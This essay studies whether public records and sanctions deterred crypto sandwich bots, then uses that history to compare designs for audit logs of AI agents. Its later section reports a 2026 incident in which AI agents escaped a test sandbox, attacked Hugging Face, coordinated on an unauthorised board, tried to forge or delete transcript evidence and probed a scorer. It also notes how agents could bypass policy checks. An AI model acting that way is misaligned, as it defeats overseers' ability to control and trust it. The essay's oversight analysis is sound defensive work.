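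The researchers' data on how long bots stayed active show no sign that complaints worked. Many bots kept trading profitably for years, and the researchers attribute the departure of some leading ones to outdated strategies. The sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth later traded for more than three years under a name that the press reported widely.

Complaints can cost a shop its customers, but a sandwich bot does not need its victims' consent. Victims can only hide their trades, set a tighter limit on the loss they will accept per trade, or leave the market. In data from Mancino and Rezzoli, 2,103 of 36,205 victims made no further transaction within 60 days of the first attack on them. Even if some of them left in protest, all bots lost those potential targets, so the bot that had attacked them bore only part of the loss.

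### The fall in public sandwich attacks on Ethereum

The daily number of sandwich attacks on public Ethereum trades dropped sharply from late 2024, according to Heimbach and colleagues. To see whether the bots had changed, it helps to split the count into three parts:

attacks = total swaps × public share of swaps × attacks per public swap.

The first two parts can fall even if the bots behave as before. The move to private channels cut the public share of swaps by more than two thirds between mid-2023 and mid-2026. If the other two parts had stayed constant, the number of attacks would have fallen by the same proportion.

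Counts from Mancino and Rezzoli allow a rough version of this calculation for two months of 2024. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

| Public trades | November | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims of sandwich attacks | 86,906 | 50,980 | −41% |
| Victims' trades and other ordinary swaps | 2,018,666 | 1,635,384 | −19% |
| Victims' share of these trades | 4.3% | 3.1% | −28% |

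If the same share of public swaps had been attacked in December as in November, there would have been about 70,400 victims. The drop in public swaps therefore accounts for about 16,500 of the 35,900 fewer victims, and the lower attack rate accounts for the rest.

The lower rate might reflect restraint, but users may also have set tighter minimums, or the trades left in the public mempool may have been less profitable to attack. The archive behind the figures also has gaps, which can make public trades look private. One operator's decisions could affect the total, since a single bot made more than half of the public attacks Heimbach and colleagues counted over three years.

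Fees are a less likely cause of the longer decline. Among the bots that specialised in private trades, the two largest in 2024 spent 86 and 53 per cent of their gross profit on fees. The two still active in mid-2026 spent 37 and 30 per cent. Heimbach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to cheaper transactions on Ethereum. Lower gas costs should also have made small attacks on public trades more worthwhile.

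The number of attacks can fall without an equal fall in harm, because a few large attacks can outweigh many small ones. In the private attacks that Mancino and Rezzoli measured, the median loss was about $27, the mean was $137 and the largest was $2,745. Neither study tracks victims' total losses over several years, and neither connects the decline to a complaint or a publication that named a bot.

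### The cost of starting again

Exposure is most likely to deter someone who has a lasting identity, depends on repeated business and could lose that business. Suppose a party gains g a year from harmful conduct, and would lose L if its partners stopped dealing with it. Let p be the chance that they find out and do so. If the party cares only about money, exposure deters it when

p × L > g.

For example, a validator might earn $100,000 a year by helping sandwich bots, but lose $300,000 of other income if its backers left. Exposure would deter it only if the chance of its backers leaving was more than one in three.

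An operator who can start again at a new address, at a cost of c, never has to lose more than c. The condition becomes

p × min(L, c) > g.

If a new contract costs $1,000 and the bot earns $100,000 a year, the operator has no reason to stop even if exposure is certain.

The seven linked bots that attacked private Ethereum trades show how easily an operator can change addresses. Between July 2024 and June 2026, apart from a long gap, activity usually passed from one contract to the next within a week. A survival study that counted each address as a separate bot would have recorded several bots leaving the market, even though their apparent operator had only replaced one contract with another. The operator may have been avoiding attention or installing better software.

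Something similar happened on Base, where one account controlled two bots that operated one after the other. All 21 accounts that sent purchases for the second bot had earlier sent transactions through the first.

An address is harder to abandon if it gives access to something valuable. Order-flow auctions that approve searchers individually can threaten to remove any who misuse a trade, but someone has to work out which searcher did it.

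Mining pools had more to lose from exposure than bots did, because they operated under known names and the miners who supplied their computing power could leave. Daian and colleagues found no sign that pools were colluding with arbitrage bots in 2019. They asked whether fear of exposure might explain this, but did not test the idea. Weintraub and colleagues later linked two named pools to sandwich attacks, so any such fear did not deter every pool.

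### Sanctions on Solana validators

Solana is a better test because its validators depend on other people's money. Holders of SOL, the network's currency, can delegate it to a validator, and a validator with more delegated SOL produces more blocks and earns more.

The Solana Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the network, delegates some of its own SOL to smaller validators. Blockworks' *Solana Foundation begins pruning validators from delegation program* reports that participants, who must pass identity checks, get help with some of their costs for a year. It cites an estimate that 72 per cent of validators receive SOL from the Foundation.

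Helius, a company that supplies infrastructure for Solana, estimates in *The Solana Foundation Delegation Program & the Challenges Facing Long-tail Validators* that about 897 participants would struggle to stay profitable if the programme ended. They made up 57 per cent of all Solana validators.

On 9 June 2024, Tim Garcia, who managed the Solana Foundation's relations with validators, announced that it had removed several operators from its programme for taking part in sandwich attacks. SolanaFloor's *Solana Foundation Defends Users Against Sandwich Attacks* (2024) quotes him as saying on the chat service Discord that "decisions in this matter are final" and reports that he said enforcement would continue. The crypto news site ForkLog reports that 32 operators were removed, and that together they held 1.5 million SOL, or about 0.5 per cent of the programme's total.

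Garcia said in the statement that the Foundation was detecting operators who joined mempools that allowed sandwich attacks. These private channels let bots read pending trades, and they had spread after Jito stopped offering that access in March 2024. ForkLog, citing CoinDesk, reports that one of them, DeezNode, gave its validators half of the profits. A finished block does not show who leaked a trade, so the Foundation may have needed evidence from outside the blockchain.

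Stake pools, which collect SOL from many holders and distribute it among validators, imposed sanctions too. One pool, Marinade, put validators on a blocklist in February 2025. Jito's own pool removed more in October 2025. Heimbach and colleagues cite a news report that it banned 15 after data emerged of widespread sandwich attacks. This is fairly direct evidence that exposure can lead to sanctions when a known backer can withdraw its money. Jito's pool had earlier helped to fund the practice. ForkLog reports a Jito Foundation statement that 10 per cent of the pool's SOL was with validators running private mempools.

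Unchained (2024) quotes a critic who objected that validators' dependence on subsidies let the Solana Foundation enforce its opinions. The critic argued that the Foundation should build protocols that do not need such policing. Thalita Franklin of Chorus One, a company that runs validators, replied that the removals raised awareness and helped form a social consensus.

The Foundation's sanction was limited. A validator removed from the programme lost its subsidy but could keep producing blocks if it had enough SOL from other sources.

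### Whether attacks on Solana fell or moved

Heimbach and colleagues divide their Solana data into five periods. Each period after the first begins with an intervention. They call a validator over-represented if its blocks contained more than 1.5 times as many attacks as its share of block production would predict. The last two columns below are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Start of period | Event | Attacks per day | Share in blocks of over-represented validators | Attacks per day in those blocks | Attacks per day in other blocks |
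|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Study begins | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| March 2024 | Jito closes its mempool | 28,000 | 7% | 2,000 | 26,000 |
| June 2024 | Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% | 7,400 | 38,600 |
| February 2025 | Marinade blocks validators | 26,000 | 9% | 2,300 | 23,700 |
| October 2025 | Jito's pool removes validators | 20,000 | 2% | 400 | 19,600 |

Attacks surged late in the first period, which the period's average doesn't show, and peaked at 125,169 per day just before Jito closed its mempool. The count then dropped abruptly. The share of attacks in over-represented validators' blocks also had its largest fall at this point, three months before the Foundation removed anyone. Jito said the mempool was harming Solana's users, so it may have acted because the harm was visible and it had a reputation to protect. But closing the mempool cut off the bots'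 information, so it could reduce attacks without the bots' operators choosing to stop.

Attacks increased after the Foundation's removals. Blockworks' *Solana ecosystem reckons with sandwich attacks* reported that validators with private mempools were finding it harder to do business. That could be true of the validators that lost support, even though bots found other ways to attack. The rise in the over-represented share from 7 to 16 per cent is less certain, because Heimbach and colleagues classified only validators with at least 5,000 blocks in a period, and fewer small validators would have reached that number in the three months before the removals.

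The later figures are stronger evidence that the sanctions worked. Between the third period and the fifth, daily attacks in over-represented validators' blocks fell from about 7,400 to 400. Some validators may have stopped helping bots, while others may have lost so much SOL that they produced few blocks or shut down.

From the third period to the fourth, attacks fell by about 20,000 per day, but only about 5,100 of that drop was in over-represented validators' blocks. Fear of sanctions could have influenced other validators too, but these counts are not adjusted for trading volume, so a drop in trading could have reduced attacks without any change in validators' behaviour.

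Bots also increasingly spread their attacks over several blocks, often from different validators. The share of attacks that took place within a single block fell from about 85 per cent after the Foundation's removals to 21 per cent after Marinade's blocklist and 4 per cent after the removals by Jito's pool.

Some of this change may have been a response to scrutiny. Attacks that used separate accounts or split up a trade became much more common around the time Jito closed its mempool. The researchers think the attackers were most likely trying to avoid detection. From mid-2025, bots increasingly split their purchases or sales into several parts, and by mid-2026 they did this in about 6 per cent of attacks.

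The weaker evidence against validators could therefore mean either that they leaked less or that their leaks went undetected. Heimbach and colleagues consider leaks by particular validators unlikely to explain most attacks in the final period, because few validators had an unusual number of attacks in their blocks. But Solana sends a pending trade to several upcoming validators, so a validator that leaked the trade could contribute to an attack in another validator's block, and counting attacks by block would miss its role.

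From 2025, the clearest pattern was instead that victims were concentrated among users of trading applications such as Axiom. Some of these users may have been caught in attacks aimed at someone else, so the researchers also examined attacks with only one victim. Axiom's users were still about eight times as common among these victims as expected from their share of trading.

Axiom is a named business whose customers can leave, so exposure could damage its reputation. But without proof that Axiom leaked the trades, the company can dispute the accusation, and customers have less reason to leave.

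### Relays and builders that exclude transactions

Ethereum's relays and builders also have names and deal repeatedly with validators. After the US Treasury sanctioned the mixing service Tornado Cash in August 2022, some of them excluded transactions involving the listed addresses. Public dashboards showed which ones, and critics could urge validators to use others. Mancino and Rezzoli cite research that compared blocks from builders with blocks that validators assembled themselves, and found patterns consistent with censorship in the builders' blocks.

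The share of blocks from relays that exclude transactions could fall even if this publicity had no effect. Validators also choose relays by the bids they carry, so a new relay without a filter could attract them with higher payments. Better evidence of an effect would be that validators named by critics switched relays sooner than similar unnamed validators, or that a relay changed its policy soon after criticism and gave the criticism as its reason.

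Exposure could also lead an operator to exclude more sanctioned transactions rather than fewer. A dashboard that shows critics which relays exclude these transactions also shows the authorities which relays accept them, and an operator might fear prosecution more than criticism.

Exclusion is also harder to detect than a sandwich attack. The chain records what a builder included, but a transaction might be missing because it arrived too late or offered too low a fee. A reliable dashboard therefore needs finished blocks plus records of either pending transactions or operators' stated policies.

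### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of publishing completed trades, researchers would need a similar market that kept them hidden. The six networks that Heimbach and colleagues studied all publish completed trades, but they differ in who can read a trade before it is completed. Researchers therefore can't use the contrast between 28 million attacks on Solana and none by persistent bots on Arbitrum to measure the effect of a public record.

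Centralised exchanges hide much of their customers' activity, but they also work differently from decentralised ones and face different rules. Daian and colleagues suspected in 2019 that misconduct might be even worse on centralised exchanges, but could not check without privileged access. Hiding trades usually hides attacks too, so researchers would need inside data to compare the two kinds of exchange.

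They could come closer to measuring the effect of sanctions by following individual Solana validators:

effect = change among removed validators − change among similar validators that stayed.

Suppose both groups began with three times as many attacks as expected. If the removed group fell to the expected number and the other group fell to twice that number, the removals would account for half of the removed group's decline. This could understate the effect, because the other group might also have behaved better for fear of being removed next. Heimbach and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and it would not separate the effect of exposure from the effect of losing money.

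### Repairs that did not depend on reform

Defenders of transparency can reply that a public record can show users and developers where they need protection, whether or not it shames bot operators. Mancino and Sevim's history of MEV describes defences that developed in response to each period's problems. Early ones included commit–reveal schemes, in which a user first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of an action and reveals the action only when it is too late for a bot to get ahead of it.

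Outsiders can also use the public record to check a network's claims about its own protection. Tron said in 2024 that its ordering rule blocked about 98 per cent of front-running and that the bots behind the rest mostly failed. Heimbach and colleagues found that the twelve persistent sandwich bots on Tron succeeded in 74 to 96 per cent of their attacks. This contradicts the claim that most attempts failed, but it does not show how many other attacks the rule prevented.

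Such evidence can also lead to specific changes. For example, Heimbach and colleagues recommend that auctions hide trades that are unlikely to earn a rebate, which wouldn't require anyone to identify the attacker.

These defences depended only partly on public records. After pending transactions on Base leaked, incident reports and software records explained the fault and its fixes, while the completed trades showed when the bot that seems to have exploited the leak stopped attacking.

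## What the precedent implies for logs of AI agents' actions

When a trading bot buys a token on Ethereum, the transaction on the chain is the purchase itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts such transactions, which change rights and obligations, with trading signals, which can be wrong without moving any assets. A log of an AI agent's actions usually reports something that happened elsewhere. If an agent sends an email, a mail server delivers it and separate software logs it. The email arrives even if the log entry is missing or false.

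Every purchase a bot makes from an on-chain exchange is recorded as a transaction, so the chain's record of those purchases is complete. The same is true of an AI agent's trades on a blockchain. For the agent's other work, the log's completeness and accuracy depend on the software that writes it.

### What a hash can and cannot protect

Many proposals protect a log with a hash chain, which links entries as Ethereum links its blocks, so that later edits are detectable. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) both use this method. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards. Individuals can submit them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and each version expires after at most six months.

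Dembowski points out that anyone who controls both the log file and the agent's signing key can rewrite the whole chain with new hashes and signatures. One remedy is to publish a hash of the log at intervals somewhere the attacker cannot alter it, such as a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, describes a design based on this idea. The operator puts selected events into a fixed format, hashes them and publishes only the hashes, keeping the messages, approvals and other content in its own storage.

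To save space, the operator can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If it covers 1,024 entries, an auditor needs only ten other hashes to confirm that a given entry belongs to it.

A successful check shows that this exact record existed by the time the blockchain included its hash. Brömme stresses that the check does not show that the record is true or that the log is complete. A compromised system could suppress a real message and submit a harmless substitute, and the blockchain would preserve the hash of the false version. The paper does not test the design.

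Brömme's motivation was a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during internal security tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated. According to Brömme's summary, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The investigators also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, and reported limited demonstrations in which forging a tool call (an agent's request to another program) worked. Hashes stored out of the agents' reach would have exposed later edits to the hashed entries, but not a forged call that the logging software had accepted as real.

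*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another Internet-Draft, tries to make omissions detectable too. The operator numbers each consequential action and sends a signed record to an independent custodian. If the custodian receives records 41 and 43 but not 42, someone has to explain the gap. The draft treats such gaps as evidence of suppression even when an attacker has compromised the logging software. But if that software doesn't number an action, the next action becomes number 42 and the sequence has no gap.

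The operator and the custodian could also collude to fabricate or suppress records, which Emirdag calls a fundamental limitation of a two-party system. Another draft on the IETF website adds independent witnesses who countersign the log's hashes, and describes the system as already in use at one registry. More witnesses make it harder to rewrite the log secretly, but they also see only what the operator submits.

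An outsider can find omissions in an agent's log by comparing it with a record that the operator does not control. If the agent's log lists 48 payments and the bank's lists 50, two are missing from the agent's log. The bank's list is more reliable evidence because the bank carries out the payments it records, just as Ethereum carries out the trades it records.

A complete log may still lack the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recorded actions from recoverable ones. A log might show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the result. If a rule requires human approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. One measure the paper proposes is the share of an agent's work phases that the log covers, but it acknowledges that this measure cannot by itself distinguish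 a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay may not be the main obstacle to better logs.

### Five design choices

The table compares Ethereum's record with what current proposals specify for agents. The last column is an inference from the history of trading bots and may not hold for every kind of work agents do.

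| Design choice | Trading bots on Ethereum | Proposed agent logs | Inference from the bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| When entries become visible | Often before execution, always afterwards | Mostly afterwards, sometimes before execution to a supervisor | Early public access lets rivals act first |
| What readers see | Amounts, addresses and instructions | Often hashes, times and identifiers | Readers can copy methods and exploit habits |
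| Link to a responsible party | An address | A registered operator or an identifier | A name matters little if starting again is cheap |
| Reasons | None | Sometimes a hash of the agent's reasoning | Actions alone can leave intent unclear |
| Who can act on a finding | Users, exchanges, financial backers and courts | Operators, auditors, customers and regulators | Sanctions need a party with something to withhold |

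Anyone can see pending transactions in Ethereum's public mempool, so white hats can use it to stop thefts and sandwich bots can use it to find victims. An agent's operator can avoid this conflict by showing a pending action only to someone who can block it. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a 2024 paper, suggests flagging financial transactions above a certain amount for the user to review. Dembowski's draft uses a program that checks each action against a policy. If the program refuses an action, it must write a signed record of the refusal before returning an error. Dembowski warns that an agent could bypass the check if it can create a log without a policy attached.

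*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record of each decision to allow, deny or question an action. This record shows what the agent had permission to do. Another draft on the IETF website covers what the agent actually did, including cases where something stopped it. An auditor needs both records to find an agent that received permission for one payment and made a different one.

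### A purchasing agent and four suppliers

Suppose a furniture maker's agent buys 1,000 motors a month and may pay up to $100 each. Four suppliers can each make a motor for $80, and all quote $95. One supplier then offers this month's motors at $84 each because it has surplus stock. The agent logs its instructions, the quotes and the final order.

The effects below are inferences from the blockchain evidence and simple economic reasoning, not results from a study of purchasing agents.

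| Method | What a rival buyer learns | What colluding suppliers learn | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | The $84 offer while it is still open | Who is undercutting, before the order | Everything logged, perhaps in time to intervene |
| Delayed publication | The agent's past prices and habits | Who undercut earlier | Everything logged, after the delay |
| Commitment opened to an auditor | That an entry exists, and perhaps when the agent made it | Little about prices if the commitment is secure | The auditor sees the contents, but the public does not |

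#### Immediate publication

A rival buyer who reads the $84 offer could bid $85 for the surplus stock. If the furniture maker then has to buy at $95, it pays $11,000 more for its motors. The rival benefits from the agent's search without doing any of it, much as automated copying let bots take trades that others had found. The suppliers can also read that the agent may pay $100, so they know how far they could raise their prices.

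Publication could help the furniture maker if the suppliers are competing hard. A supplier that sees the $84 offer might quote $83, and further offers could push the price towards $80. But if the suppliers want to keep the price at $95, they can watch for a lower quote and match it before the agent orders, so that undercutting gains nothing. Public bids could support tacit cooperation between bots on Ethereum in the same way, although the evidence did not establish whether the bots cooperated.

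#### Delayed publication

Delaying publication of the log protects the surplus stock from the rival buyer. It may also disrupt collusion, depending on how many orders the agent places before the log becomes public.

Suppose all four suppliers quote $95 every month and the agent chooses one at random. Together they make $15,000 a month, and each expects a quarter of it. A supplier that secretly quotes slightly less wins every order until the others find out, d orders later. Competition then drives everyone's profit to zero. Let δ be the value of a dollar of profit from the next order relative to a dollar from this one. Sticking to $95 is at least as profitable as undercutting if

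(1/4) / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − δᵈ) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵈ ≥ 0.75.

If δ is 0.98, the suppliers can sustain the high price with a delay of up to 14 orders, but with a delay of 15, undercutting becomes more profitable. Publishing the log after three months would therefore still let them detect undercutting soon enough to deter it.

Real suppliers might find out sooner by other means, such as noticing a run of lost orders. But that is weak evidence, because a supplier with a fair one-in-four chance of winning each order still loses ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Suppliers could find out for certain by checking a public log.

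Old entries can also reveal how the agent negotiates. If it always accepts the first quote below $90, a supplier that might have offered $84 can offer $89 instead. People who set traps for trading bots also exploited predictable behaviour. But delayed publication lets anyone look for signs of collusion, such as four suppliers quoting the same price every month. Identical prices would justify an investigation but would not prove collusion, since competitors with similar costs may charge similar prices.

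#### A commitment opened later

The agent can instead publish a commitment to each entry as it makes it:

C = H(r, m),

where H is a hash function, m is the entry and r is a long random number that stays secret. Later, the operator gives both m and r to an auditor, who computes the hash and compares it with C.

The random number matters because prices are easy to guess. There are only 2,001 possible prices between $80.00 and $100.00, counting in cents. If the agent published H(m) for an entry that contained only the price, a rival could hash all 2,001 and look for a match. Searchers on Ethereum could use a similar comparison to link hidden trades across two auctions. Emirdag's draft specifies a plain SHA-256 hash for each redacted value, so a reader with access to the record could test guesses in this way. (SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.)

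Information can also leak from fields that nobody thought to hide. In an example in Sharif's draft, an agent transfers £500. The entry for the payment contains only a hash of the payment details, but the entry for the agent's decision lists an estimated cost of 500.00 GBP.

Even a log entry with no readable contents shows when it was made and where it falls in the sequence. Emirdag warns that this information can reveal how often an agent acts and in what patterns, and recommends restricting access to it as strictly as access to the contents. In the purchasing example, suppliers might infer from a burst of entries late in the month that the agent is running short of time. The operator could hide the burst by publishing one Merkle root every day, regardless of how many entries the agent had made.

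An operator can prepare two accounts of the same negotiation, commit to both and open only the more flattering one. The auditor therefore needs a single numbered sequence in which every entry has to be accounted for. Emirdag's draft requires such a sequence and requires the custodian to show every reader the same version of the log.

Commitments shift the work of checking to the auditor. If the auditor overlooks the four identical quotes, no outside researcher can find them. The auditor may also be unable to read everything. Suppose it opens k entries at random after the operator has committed to all of them. If a fraction q of the entries break a rule, the probability of finding at least one is about

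1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of entries record violations, an auditor who opens 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry in 10,000 records a violation, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Random checks are therefore better for catching frequent, minor violations than a single disastrous payment. Brömme suggests treating high-impact events, such as data transfers and changes to an agent's privileges, separately from routine messages. An auditor could open every high-impact entry and only a sample of the routine ones.

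### Responsible parties and public ratings

An agent log can identify an operator more clearly than an Ethereum address does. Emirdag's draft requires operators to register their signing keys under an organisational identity, but makes it optional to identify the person or institution the agent serves. Dembowski's draft requires an identifier for whoever authorised the agent, but this can be a string that means nothing to an outsider.

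Several parties may share responsibility for one action. Gong describes a financial institution that delegates a task to an agent, which may depend on an AI model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) that an audit has to connect the user's intent to the resulting actions across these organisations. If the furniture maker's agent asks another company's agent to collect quotes, a log from either company alone may not show which agent ignored the price limit.

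Some developers have put agents' identities on public blockchains. ERC-8004, a specification that reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, defines three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback about agents and checks of their work. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures its use across 16 networks in a survey with data up to 1 September 2026.

| Measure | Total | Addresses behind it | Average per address |
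|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registrations | 530,266 | 321,100 | 1.7 |
| Feedback calls | 505,567 | 21,872 | 23 |

The number of addresses that wrote feedback was only about 7 per cent of the number that registered agents. On one network, BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 feedback entries, an average of 274 each. On another, Gnosis, a single address wrote all the feedback. Someone who checked only whether an agent had ratings would not notice how few addresses had written them.

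Ratings concentrated in a few addresses may still be honest. A marketplace might use one address to submit ratings from thousands of customers, but readers would then have to trust the marketplace. One person can also easily create many addresses, so a large number of addresses does not prove that there are many raters. On Monad, 8,581 addresses registered almost exactly one agent each, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people creating disposable addresses to collect free tokens.

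Ratings can also be less informative than their number suggests when they share a common influence. If every pair of n ratings has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 ratings are worth about two independent ones. If one dishonest person wrote all 100, collecting more of them would only repeat the same bias.

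The same survey found that public payment records could give a misleading impression of activity. It examined x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services. On 4 December 2025, one x402 contract on Base processed 2,544 payments totalling $103,687. At least 42 per cent of that sum was the same money counted again as addresses passed it on. Each payment happened, but the total overstated what users spent on services.

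Shen and colleagues recommend making registration and feedback harder to fake, for example by requiring a deposit or proof that each rater is a different person. A deposit would also help meet the identity condition for deterrence, because an operator who abandoned an identity with a bad reputation would lose money. But it would not show that an honest-looking rating was true. The technical rules are also still changing. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents were final.

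### Recorded reasoning

The blockchain could not show whether a bot's operator meant to harm a particular user. Many AI agents produce text as they work through a task, and a log could include that text. Chan suggests that records of an agent's reasoning or memory could help explain why it malfunctioned during a long task.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why such explanations matter. METR (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. A list of the systems they entered would probably not have been enough to tell which aim they had. The aim affects the remedy, because protecting the answer keys better would not have removed the agents' motive to understand the scorer.

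Recorded reasoning can also give an investigator a claim to check. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $95 despite an offer of $84, and its recorded reason is that the cheaper supplier had withdrawn. The investigator can look for the withdrawal in the supplier's messages. If it isn't there, the agent may have misread a message, invented the withdrawal or received a false report from another program.

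The main objection is that an agent's stated reason may not be what determined its action. The system whose conduct is in question writes the reason itself, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for a choice that depended on something else. Xia and colleagues note that formal verification can check a rule-based bot against its specification, but that current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor therefore has no general way to prove that the recorded reasoning led to the action.

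Sharif and Emirdag both include an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. The hash can show that nobody rewrote the text afterwards, but it cannot show that the explanation was accurate to begin with. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) calls it essential to demonstrate that recorded behaviour truthfully represents actual behaviour. That is harder for reasoning than for payments, because no bank or supplier has an independent record of what led to the agent's choice.

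Publishing agents' recorded reasoning could make it less useful. If developers reward agents for explanations that look good to the public, they may get better explanations without better conduct. Agents may also tamper with the evidence, as the attempts to alter transcripts in the Hugging Face case suggest. These are reasons to restrict access to the reasoning and check it against other evidence, but not to discard it.

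An auditor could check an agent's stated reason for a choice by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose the agent claims to have chosen a supplier for its fast delivery. The auditor could run the agent 100 times with the original offers and 100 times with that supplier's delivery time increased from three days to ten. If the agent chooses the supplier 90 times in the first set and 88 in the second, delivery time probably had little influence. If the number falls from 90 to 15, the stated reason becomes much more credible.

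To rerun an AI agent's action, an auditor needs the original inputs, the same version of the agent and a safe copy of the tools it used, as well as the log entry. A language model may make different choices from the same inputs, so one rerun proves little, whereas replaying an Ethereum transaction from the same starting state gives the same result.

### Who can act on a finding

Chan writes that information alone is not enough to reduce risks, because someone has to be able to use it and act in time. The companies that run agents for users are well placed to do this because they can usually see an agent's inputs and outputs and can stop it. But they may also be the ones under investigation, so an outside reader of the logs needs some power over them.

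The history of trading bots suggests that power over an operator comes from relationships the operator wants to keep. Backers could withdraw their money from Solana validators, but victims of an anonymous sandwich bot had nothing to withdraw. With AI agents, a bank could refuse an agent's payments, or a large customer could end its contract with the operator. Chan suggests that a bank could require a digital signature identifying an agent before letting it use the bank's services. This requirement could also cover people who run agents on their own computers, where no service provider keeps a log.

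Chan warns that those who collect logs could use them for surveillance or sell personal data, and that services might reject agents from companies they have not approved. A bank that needs to confirm an agent's payment limit does not need the agent's emails. Chan suggests concentrating logging on high-stakes areas such as finance and law or, when the details are unnecessary, recording only that an agent used a certain tool.

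Regulators could demand records that competitors never see. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but this does not make the logs public. In a draft, Sharif expected the requirement to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

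Restricting access would make it harder for outsiders to find problems in agent logs, whereas independent researchers found many of the attacks on Ethereum without needing permission. Yet the public record did not guarantee that anyone would look, and almost all the attacks on trading bots that Yang and colleagues found had gone unreported. Agent logs may be harder to search, since a misleading email or a bad hiring decision does not follow a standard pattern as a token swap does. An operator could give several independent auditors access to the contents and let them publish their methods and findings. This arrangement would keep a purchasing agent's live offers hidden from suppliers and prevent the operator from keeping an unfavourable finding secret by choosing a single compliant auditor.
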